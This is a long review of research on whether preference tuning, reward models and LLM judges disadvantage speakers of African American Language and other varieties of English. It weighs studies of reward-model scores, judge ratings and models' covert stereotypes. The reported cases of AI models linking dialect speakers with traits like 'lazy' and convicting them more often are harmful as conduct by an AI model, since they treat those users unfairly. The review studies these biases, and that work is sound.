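The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training usually stops short of it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They argue that stopping early reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is skewed. They also tuned two small models in the standard way and measured the distance between each model's answers and its reward model's preferences, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B the distance was 2.23. A method they designed to match the preferences reduced it only to 1.57, so training can fall short of its target under either method.

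The narrowing is easier to see in writing style. When Slocum and colleagues tuned a model with DPO and asked it for short stories about a doctor, it kept using the same doctor's name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which most of the narrowing happened during DPO, while training on example conversations preserved variety. After tuning, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one factual test got answers that all meant the same thing, though a factual question may have only one correct answer. Narrowing may also have other causes. The same paper mentions a study that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on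 the model and the data.

Developers often want to amplify the majority's choice. If 60% of raters recognise the correct dose of a medicine, they don't want an assistant that gives the wrong dose 40% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should be able to identify a misconception that half the population believes, but should not repeat it in half its answers. Slocum and colleagues add that raters in one widely used dataset disagree 37% of the time, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error, which amplification helps to remove.

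The same calculation applies to facts and to tastes, so a 60 to 40 split over a dose and a 60 to 40 split over a dialect both become 98 to 2. I would count the first change as a correction and the second as a loss, but the developer can't tell from a stored pair whether it reflects a fact or a taste.

### Differences that nobody recorded

Dialect is one of many things about a rater that can affect a choice without appearing in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these things "hidden context", which also includes a rater's income, mood, and which of two sets of instructions the rater was following. They proved that standard training combines these hidden differences by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them. For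 a chatbot's answers, the Borda count is the average chance that an answer beats another answer drawn from the alternatives.

When training has found the best-fitting rewards, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by how often they win. This assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen reward for every answer, conditions that no real reward model meets. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO follows the same rule under similar assumptions.

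A Borda count measures how often people prefer something but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth +10 to the other 20%. Including it is worth +1.2 on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot is equally likely to mention or omit the grant before tuning, it would mention the grant in about one in a million replies afterward.

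Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Halpern and colleagues give a simple reason: choices split 50 to 50 both when people don't care which answer they get and when they divide evenly into two passionate camps. The Borda ranking agrees with the average when raters differ only by random noise that is much the same for every answer. But differences in income or dialect aren't random noise, because they push the same people in the same direction each time.

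Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings risks giving the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. Raters can also exaggerate. In the wine-stain example, the dialect speakers could pick the dialect reply every time, even when they liked the other one better. The pooled choice would then be 56 to 44. The tuned model would write the dialect reply about 8 times in 100 instead of 2, which is about the most a minority of this size can achieve by voting together.

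The Borda count also favours compromise. Halpern and colleagues note its old reputation for ranking bland candidates that few people mind above distinctive ones that some love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of users: one strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary wins, even though long and short summaries have a higher average value. But putting their numbers into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the medium summary only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival, so a small error in the data could reverse the result.

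The alternatives raters see can matter as much as who the raters are. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equal groups disagree about two answers, and a third answer is rarely shown. Raising the third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. The researchers found a similar reversal using a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. They had to estimate the strength of people's preferences from the answers, so this is closer to a simulation than to a test of a chatbot.

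Some developers remove disagreement before training by asking several raters about each pair of answers and keeping only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with a rule that ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the wine-stain example, a panel of five raters drawn at random would favour the standard reply about 68% of the time, instead of 60%. After tuning with β at 0.1, about one reply in 2,100 would be in dialect.

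### A taste for familiar text

So far the example has assumed that most raters slightly prefer standard English. They may do so because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used two base models to measure how predictable each answer's wording was. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. When the difference in predictability was one standard deviation larger, the odds that they did so were 42% to 47% higher.

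They then checked four other datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match these answers for correctness, and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable. Some of the apparent preference for familiar writing could therefore come from people choosing the clearer explanation.

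If the bias is real, it compounds the original model's habits. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its original probability, where α is the strength of the bias. Among equally useful answers, tuning then raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Suppose α and β are both 0.1, so that the power is 2. A style that the original model used nine times in ten would now appear almost 99 times in 100, without any rater having found it more useful. (Their own estimates of α are larger, but they come from the average predictability of each word or piece of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the two are not directly comparable.)

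Zhang and colleagues did not study dialect, but base models tend to predict standard English even after an AAL opening, so an AAL answer will usually have a low probability before preference training. It would then be at a disadvantage both because the model seldom writes it and because raters mark down unfamiliar wording. Raters who grew up with AAL may well find such an answer familiar even when a base model gives it a low probability, which is another reason it matters who the raters are.

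The less typical answers are still available after tuning. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, and it told the same one about a fork in the road each time. When they asked for five jokes along with the probability of each, it gave five different ones. Across their creative-writing tests, prompts like this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. However, users have to know to ask for probabilities, and most will not do so.

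### Preferences that tuning makes harder to see

Tuning may also change how well a model distinguishes the answers that other people prefer. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) ran chosen and rejected answers through open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each kind of answer, they averaged the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The two averages already differed in base models, and tuning moved them up to 40% further apart on standard preference datasets.

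The opposite happened on PRISM, whose raters come from many countries. The base model separated chosen from rejected answers, but the gap was much smaller or absent in the tuned version. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that tuned models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream. If so, a developer who uses a tuned model as a rater would apply an earlier group of raters' preferences to everyone else.

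The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers report detailed statistics for the standard datasets, but for PRISM they mainly describe the pattern and plot one example, from a model with only a billion parameters. The distance between averages is also an imperfect measure of what a model can distinguish. On the standard datasets, the performance of a simple classifier that read the activations usually changed by less than 3 percentage points after tuning, even though the averages had moved apart. Likewise, the smaller gap on PRISM might not mean that the model lost information.

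According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), each PRISM conversation has only one participant, so no two people judge the same answers, and nobody can check whether a surprising choice reflects a different taste or a careless click. Carelessness can't explain the whole result, since the base model separated the same choices. But PRISM's raters all wrote in English, mostly about controversial subjects, so the study is better evidence of whose opinions a tuned model can recognise than of whose English it can recognise.

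## Do reward models score dialect lower?

A reward model gives each answer a score, so researchers can test which variety of English it favours by scoring the same answer in two varieties. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) did this with 17 openly available reward models. Twelve were ordinary reward models, and the other five were assistants tuned with DPO, where an answer's score is how much tuning raised or lowered its probability. The largest model had about 19 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

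Hardly any preference data exists in AAL, so Mire and colleagues made their own. They took RewardBench, a public test in which every item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and removed the items that contained computer code. They applied two sets of ten rules to the remaining 1,843 items. One set changes grammar, such as by dropping "is", and the other changes spelling to suggest pronunciation, so "the" can become "deh". Both sets came from earlier projects in which AAL speakers checked the output. Three speakers judged each grammar rule correct at least 91% of the time. Linguistics students rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

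### Results on the rewritten benchmark

The 17 models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on 70% to 89% of the original items. All 17 did worse on the AAL versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points and about 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

In one item, the prompt is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The chosen answer is a polite refusal, and the rejected answer is "1234". One of the models scored the refusal higher in standard English. In the AAL version, the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the reason given for refusing was that only "deh owner of deh device" should know the number. The same model scored "1234" higher than this refusal.

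The rules had nothing to change in "1234", so the comparison was between a heavily rewritten answer and an untouched one. Three of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues print, including this one, have that imbalance. In another, "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which a human reader might also have trouble with, scored lower than "22.5". The lower accuracy may therefore come partly from a penalty on rewritten language that outweighs the merits of the answer, rather than from a failure to follow the content. Eight hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

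Mire and colleagues also compared each answer's score with the score of its AAL version. All 17 models scored the AAL versions lower, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. An effect size is the average difference divided by a measure of how much the scores vary, so it can be compared between models that use different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The tuning formula needs the gap in reward itself, so these effect sizes can't be used in it directly, but tuning tends to amplify consistent gaps like this one.

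The last experiment tested for dialect mirroring, in which an assistant answers users in the variety they wrote in. All 17 models scored the standard English answer higher than the AAL one even when the prompt was in AAL, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. With standard English prompts, the effect sizes ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. The preference for standard English was slightly weaker with AAL prompts in 13 of the models. An assistant tuned on these scores would learn to answer AAL in standard English.

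### Results on text that people wrote

Rule-generated AAL only approximates real AAL, so Mire and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most pairs consisted of an AAL tweet and a crowdworker's rewrite in standard English, and 346 came from other online sources and transcribed speech.

On these pairs, nine models scored the AAL version significantly higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Effect sizes ranged from 0.65 in favour of AAL to 0.34 in favour of standard English. The claim in the paper's abstract that reward models "frequently disprefer" AAL fits the rewritten benchmark much better than it fits these pairs.

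The nine-to-six count in favour of AAL depends on the five DPO models. Four of them leaned towards AAL, including the three with the strongest leanings of all. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, five leaned each way and two leaned neither way. The count therefore doesn't show that reward models in general favour AAL, and the safer reading is that they have no shared preference about these texts.

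Mire and colleagues found slightly more evidence of a penalty when they used a classifier to measure how AAL-like each text was. More AAL-like texts tended to score lower in nine models and higher in eight. But this method compares tweets about different subjects, and Deas and colleagues found a classifier of this kind unreliable on web text.

A later study also found no uniform penalty. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten newer reward models 1,200 reasoning problems in both standard English and AAL, each followed by the same correct answer. Five models gave significantly higher scores when the problem was in standard English, three when it was in AAL, and two showed no significant difference. Pooled across models, scores were higher for standard English on programming problems and for AAL on logic and planning problems, but all of these effects were small. Two of the reward models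 were built by the same institute on two versions of one Llama model, yet one gave higher scores for standard English and the other for AAL.

However, Yang varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. If a change in reward is the same for every answer to a prompt, it doesn't affect tuning, so these gaps might make no difference to an assistant. They also don't show how the ten models would score an answer written in AAL.

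### Four explanations

It is unclear why the rewritten benchmark gave such a uniform result when the human-written texts did not. The most worrying explanation is that reward models have learned a general penalty on AAL, but this should also have lowered the scores of the human-written AAL, and in most of the models it didn't. The models could have learned a penalty from raters who rejected AAL or from the language models they were built on. Raters would have had few examples to reject, because the public preference datasets behind these models averaged between 0.05 and 0.08 for resemblance to AAL, on a scale where the human-written AAL texts averaged 0.39.

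A less sinister possibility is that reward models give lower scores to any text unlike their training text, whoever wrote it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gives this some support. Ten reward models scored single words as answers to a question about the best thing, and all ten tended to give common English words higher scores. The paper compares this to the way people come to like things they see often.

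But Yang's measurements suggest that unfamiliarity can't fully explain the lower scores. The human-written AAL tweets had about 2.9 times the perplexity of their standard versions, meaning they were much harder for language models to predict. For a set of AAL texts made with grammar rules, the figure was 3.1. If unfamiliar wording alone lowered scores, the tweets' scores should have dropped nearly as much as those of rule-made text. (This comparison is rough, because Yang's rule-made texts were not the ones Mire and colleagues used, and lacked the respelling.) Yang also found that word fragments that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate". But the question was what the greatest thing ever is, so the difference may have more to do with how poorly words like "Calculate" answer it than with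 dialect.

Reward models can even score unfamiliar languages higher. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four reward models score the same RewardBench items in 23 languages, using professional translations. English had the lowest average, and Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were among the highest. Across languages, the harder a text was for a model to predict, the higher the model scored it. One of the four was also among the 17 in *Rejected Dialects*, where it had one of the largest drops in accuracy on AAL and scored even the human-written AAL lower. For that model at least, unfamiliarity alone does not explain the low scores.

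Within a single language, the pattern for chat answers was usually reversed, with less predictable answers scoring lower. This comparison is closer to that between AAL and other varieties of English. But the study measured an answer's total unpredictability, which grows with length, so the result may partly reflect a preference for shorter answers.

A third explanation is that the rewriting produced text nobody would write. The rules raised the chosen answers' resemblance to AAL only from 0.06 to 0.10, far below the tweets' 0.39. They also made many of the answers sound less like an assistant, which may itself have lowered their scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the possibility that reward models pick up the style of the language models that wrote their training answers, and many RewardBench answers are written in that style. Tweets don't sound like an assistant in either version,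 so this effect wouldn't apply to them.

The fourth explanation is that blank prompts may have hidden a real penalty. The tweets had no prompts, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt blank, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how this affects a reward model's scores. But if it had only added noise, the effect sizes should have shrunk towards zero, and a difference of 0.65 in favour of AAL is hard to attribute to noise.

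The unnatural rewriting, including the loss of assistant style, probably explains much of the difference. The six models that also scored the human-written AAL lower may still have learned to penalize the dialect.

### An experiment that would separate them

The missing data are answers to ordinary chatbot questions written by AAL speakers, each paired with a standard English version that has the same content. A researcher could then add a rule-made AAL version, and a version in some rare but respectable style, such as the English of a Victorian letter, chosen to be as hard for a base model to predict as the AAL. The explanations predict different scores, relative to the standard English answer:

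| Version of the answer | If there is a learned penalty on AAL | If unfamiliar text scores low | If unnatural rewriting scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL written by a speaker | Lower | Lower | Same |
| AAL made by rules | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Rare but respectable style | Same | Lower | Same |

Scoring every text both with and without its prompt would show how the blank prompt affects the scores. The explanations could also be true at the same time, in which case the sizes of the gaps would matter more than their direction.

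Two easier checks need no new writing. One is to score the existing benchmark with its prompts removed. If the 17 models still agreed, the blank prompt would be a weak explanation for their disagreement over the tweets. The other is to apply the grammar rules without the respelling, since "deh" and "ba" may lower scores more than a missing "is" does.

### When a model is asked to judge

Developers also use general-purpose language models as raters, and the evidence that these score dialect lower is stronger. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three tuned models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The 2,019 pairs of tweets they used also make up most of the human-written set in *Rejected Dialects*.

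When the models rated each tweet alone, AAL versions generally got lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones. Most effects were small or moderate. Effect sizes were between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models for how articulate a tweet was, but negligible for determination. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps widened. In DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes grew by about 52% on average. Telling the models which tweet was in AAL made the side-by-side gaps even larger in two of the three models. In other versions of Llama, seeing both versions together did not consistently widen the gaps when the dialects were unlabelled.

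This matters for preference data because a model acting as a rater often compares two answers at once, whereas a reward model scores them one at a time. A model that gives standard English only slightly higher ratings when it scores answers separately could regularly pick the standard English answer when it compares them directly.

The same tweets divided the reward models but not the judges. One likely reason is that Kondapally and colleagues asked the judges about articulacy and intelligence, traits that people have long used to disparage AAL, while the reward models received a tweet and no question. Some of the judges' ratings may also reflect real differences within the pairs, since crowdworkers sometimes remove swearing when they rewrite tweets, and a tweet without swearing is arguably more polite.

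Comparing answers directly also seems to matter when they are in different languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judge models exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges chose the English answer too often. When it was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question. Perplexity explained only part of the preference. This is nearly the reverse of the 23-language result, where English scored lowest, though the tasks and most of the models were different.

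### Second-language English

Studies of second-language English suggest that judges penalise some departures from the standard but not others. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 correct answers and altered each in three ways without changing its content. In the version meant to sound non-native, a step in an algebra problem reads "2x is becoming 8". The two models that graded the answers had instructions to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

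In essays, the non-native phrasing still lowered scores by 1.35 points out of 10 with one grader and 0.90 with the other. Informal language lowered them more, by 1.90 and 1.20 points. In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero. There were only 20 essays, and the researchers invented the non-native phrasing themselves, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The contrast between subjects is more informative. Wording hardly mattered where the grader could check an answer, but most of what people ask a chatbot to write is closer to an essay than to a math problem.

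Grammatical second-language writing fared much better. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers into two versions in correct academic English, one with the wider vocabulary typical of native writers and one with the plainer vocabulary typical of non-native writers. None of the six model reviewers showed a significant preference in the main test. GPT-5.5, for example, scored the native version higher for 17% of papers, the non-native version higher for 14%, and the two equally for the rest. To check that their test could detect a bias, the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, and it then favoured the native version nearly seven times as often as the non-native one.

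The same reviewers strongly favoured confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version of a paper higher 40% of the time, and the hesitant version higher 6% of the time. A judge can therefore treat native and non-native vocabulary equally and still favour people whose education taught them to sound certain.

Using real essays avoids the problem of invented styles, but real essays also differ in quality. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a tuned model to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Within the same official proficiency band, the model scored essays by speakers of European languages higher than essays by speakers of East Asian languages. However, there were only three bands, so the two groups' essays could still differ in average quality within a band.

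### What this establishes about othering

The rewritten benchmark gives good evidence of a norm, the first of the six conditions, because Standard English scored higher whichever variety the prompt was in. Scores also changed when only the dialect did, which is the evidence needed for the second condition. But a program wrote the AAL, as in the Rufus audit, and only six of the 17 reward models put AAL written by people at a disadvantage.

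A lower reward does not by itself meet the third condition, lower value. The judge models' ratings come closer to meeting it, because they scored AAL tweets as less intelligent and less articulate than standard versions with the same meaning. That is a judgment of inferiority, whether or not a model can hold an opinion.

None of these experiments tested for reduction to the difference. Power is harder to assign, because a reward model's scores shape an assistant only after a developer chooses to use them. AAL speakers never see the scores, so any effect on them comes through the assistant that a developer trained with those scores.

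## Do finished assistants treat dialect speakers worse, and is tuning the cause?

Even if a finished assistant serves dialect speakers worse than other users, preference tuning may not be the cause. The base model may already have had the same bias, or the assistant may have learned it from example conversations before any rater compared its answers. Researchers can find out where a gap came from by comparing the same model before and after preference tuning, but few have done this. Many more have tested only finished assistants, which can show that a gap exists but not what caused it.

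### Replies to ten kinds of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected informal messages in ten varieties of English for *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. Most were letters, texts or social media posts about daily life. They sent about 50 messages in each variety to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and told it to reply. Two of the researchers then looked for ten distinctive features of each variety, such as a word or a grammatical construction, in the messages and the replies. The table gives the average of their counts.

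| Variety of English | Share kept | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| African American | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

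The figures for the two standard varieties are high because GPT-3.5 wrote much the same English to everybody, and that English was already close to those varieties, not because it was copying those users. All the British grammatical features that also appeared in the replies exist in American English. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but in only about 5% of the replies to them.

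In the other varieties, the features GPT-3.5 kept were mostly single words. When a Kenyan wrote "nyawa-choma", for example, it replied with "nyama choma", keeping the word but changing the spelling. It tended to keep more features of varieties from more populous countries, possibly because its training data included more text in those varieties.

Fleisig and colleagues also asked native speakers of each variety to rate the answers on five-point scales, since a reply in standard English isn't necessarily a bad one. Compared with its replies to the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight scored 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. But raters also found the replies to those eight about 10% more respectful. The researchers suspect that some people hear standard English as respectful.

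AAL was an exception. Its speakers did not rate the replies as more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did, and they gave some of the lowest ratings for demeaning content. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI had worked on AAL specifically, but they have no evidence that it did. Most research on dialect and language models is about AAL, so such research may be a poor guide to how models treat Jamaican or Indian users.

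These percentages are differences between average ratings, not shares of replies. A rise from 1.6 to 2 on a five-point scale would be a 25% increase, and 2 is still near the mild end. Each group also rated only the replies to its own variety, so some of the gap could come from Jamaicans and Americans using the scale differently.

When asked to write in the user's style, GPT-3.5 scored 9% higher for stereotyping and 6% lower for comprehension than in its ordinary replies. Raters found GPT-4's imitations warmer than GPT-3.5's and better at comprehension, but also 18% more stereotyping. The increase was 39% for the standard varieties and 14% for the others, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because GPT-4 stereotyped speakers of standard English more.

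### What newer assistants do

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still tend to answer in standard English. De Timmerman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025, on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAL speakers. They used only interviews by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well, because people often shift towards standard English with strangers.

The models had to recognise five grammatical features of AAL and then write the next turn of the conversation. Gemini, with its reasoning mode on, scored 0.91 on recognition, while the others scored between 0.62 and 0.69. The measure combines how many of the real features a model finds with how many of its finds are real, and a perfect score is 1. But all the models wrote less AAL than the people in the interviews had used, and Gemini with reasoning wrote the least. Its standard English can't come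 from a failure to recognise the dialect. It might come from a learned idea of how an assistant should write, or from something closer to caution about imitating people, but the output alone doesn't show which.

British English is a useful comparison because it is prestigious. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that models mostly write American English when a prompt doesn't specify a variety. Asking for British English shifts the output towards British forms, but American ones often remain the default. The models treat American English as the norm with little sign of contempt for British English, which shows that dropping a user's variety can meet the first of the six conditions for othering without meeting the third.

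Unlike these two studies, Harvey and colleagues' audit of Rufus measured whether users got what they wanted. Their method needs no special access to the model, so an outsider can repeat it on any chatbot. They also found that typos, which real customers make, worsened the problem.

The audit may understate the problem because it relies on rule-made dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that rule-made AAL lowered models' scores on reasoning problems considerably less than AAL speakers' own rewrites did. The audit used shopping questions instead, but rule-made dialect probably understates the effect there too.

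### What models infer about the speaker

An assistant can reply politely to a dialect speaker and still produce more negative judgments about them. The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. They gave a model a tweet in AAL, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and separately gave it the same tweet in standard English. After each tweet, the model completed a sentence like "A person who says this tends to be...".

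Nothing in the prompt mentions race. For each possible adjective, the researchers compare the two probabilities and average over all the pairs of tweets:

association with AAL = average of ln(probability after the AAL version ÷ probability after the standard version)

A positive number means AAL makes the adjective more likely. An adjective that is common everywhere gets no advantage, because overall frequency affects both probabilities and cancels out.

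Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, all now old: several sizes of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAL included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When prompts named Black people openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call associations with the dialect covert and associations with the named group overt.

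This is better evidence of othering than a low reward is. The adjectives plainly meet the third condition, because they are judgments of inferiority. They also suggest the fourth, reduction to the difference, because a tweet about a bad dream doesn't show whether its writer is lazy, which leaves the dialect as the model's only basis for the adjective. Hofmann and colleagues use the word "othered", but they apply it to AAL as human listeners hear it.

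They then asked the models to match speakers to 84 occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with AAL, and cook, soldier and guard were among the most. More prestigious jobs were generally less associated with AAL. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports the results by model. For GPT-3.5, the relation between a job's prestige and its association with AAL was close to zero and not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 instead linked AAL with jobs in music and entertainment, which is also a stereotype, but some of those jobs are prestigious.

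In the court experiments, the only evidence was a text by the defendant, and the models had to choose between conviction and acquittal. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second version, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for AAL and 22.8% for standard English. GPT-4 had a larger gap in convictions than the average (49.8% for AAL and 35.3% for standard English), but it chose death less often (10.5% and 6.2%). A sensible court would need more evidence than a tweet about a bad dream, and a model given real evidence might give dialect much less weight. The experiments therefore show that dialect can change a model's decision, but they don't measure how often it would do so in real cases.

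### Is it AAL, or any odd text?

Models might associate bad traits with any text that departs from standard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested this in several ways, and the earlier version gives the details. They measured how strongly a text evoked the 1933 stereotypes:

| Test text | Strength of stereotypes |
|---|---|
| AAL tweets | 0.097 |
| Standard versions of the tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
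| Stories in AAL | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) |
| "finna" (AAL for "going to") | 0.070 |
| "fixin to" (its Southern relative) | 0.033 |
| "he am going" (an invented error) | −0.005 (not significant) |

The researchers made the random errors by altering about a quarter of the words in the standard versions. The resulting text was much harder for the models to predict than AAL, yet it evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, it should have evoked them more strongly than AAL did. The effect was still substantial, but the researchers point out that random errors sometimes reproduce features of AAL, such as a missing "is", which could account for some of it.

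The comparison with other dialects is less reliable than the averages suggest. RoBERTa's score for Indian English (0.046) was nearly as high as for AAL (0.053), and T5 showed no significant association for any of the three dialects. In addition, a program wrote all three versions of the stories.

The matched tweets also differ in swearing. They come from the set whose crowdworkers made the standard versions more formal, and Harvey and colleagues found that in over 10% of pairs the AAL tweet contained more swear words than its rewrite. They argue that the set shouldn't be used for this purpose, because models may respond to the swearing. The random-error test doesn't rule this out, because the errors were added to the standard versions. But Hofmann and colleagues also tested short phrases that differ in a single feature, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". Neither contains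 a swear word, and the habitual "be" evoked the stereotypes more strongly than the other seven features they tested. So swearing may have inflated the results for tweets, but it can't have produced all the results.

A larger limitation for the question of tuning is that the researchers ran all of these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, none of which was trained on human feedback. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-4's harsher verdicts were specific to AAL.

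### Later tests of the same kind

More recent work has found similar associations in newer models and other languages. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that all ten models tested linked both AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing than they did standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst. The models associated each variety with its own set of stereotypes, which supports the conclusion that they don't treat all non-standard varieties alike.

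Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Both models were about a year old when the study appeared in November 2026. Straattaal ("street language") developed in Dutch cities with migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles, and borrows words from several languages, such as "doekoe" for money. The researchers gave each model a mixed list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words and two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. The model had to write one of the names after each word.

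On a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, Claude scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B, the lowest of the seven models, scored 0.05. Forty Dutch people who did a shorter version of the task scored 0.84. Some of this reflects knowledge, because Straattaal did develop in communities with many migrants, and a model that made no such connection would lack accurate information about the Netherlands.

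In the ratings, Claude and GPT-5.1 placed Straattaal about 45 points below standard Dutch for social class on a 100-point scale, compared with 36 points in a separate group of 83 people. But people rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively overall, while GPT-5.1 rated it only 10 points more negatively and Claude's 6-point difference was not significant. The models' averages are slightly more favourable to Straattaal than they would otherwise be, because they include answers for which the researchers had told the models to respond as Straattaal users. In that role, the models rated Straattaal above standard Dutch.

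Oldenhof and colleagues also question whether "implicit" is a meaningful term for models. In people, a reaction-time test of automatic associations correlated only weakly with the ratings they gave openly (0.19), while in models the word task correlated much more strongly with the open ratings (0.58). They suggest that both tasks may bring out the same learned associations, which is hard to reconcile with Hofmann and colleagues' view that models have covert racism beneath a polite surface.

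The two findings may be compatible, because the studies named different things. Hofmann and colleagues' overt prompts named a race. Oldenhof and colleagues named the language variety and the ethnic background of the names, and this strengthened the stereotypes. Naming the variety had the same effect in research on German dialects by Minh Duc Bui, Katharina von der Wense and colleagues. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects*, every model in that research reproduced stereotypes of dialect speakers. Labelling the AAL tweets also widened the gap in most of the models Kondapally and colleagues tested. It looks as if developers have taught models to be careful with the word "Black" but not with the names of dialects, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

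### Before and after tuning

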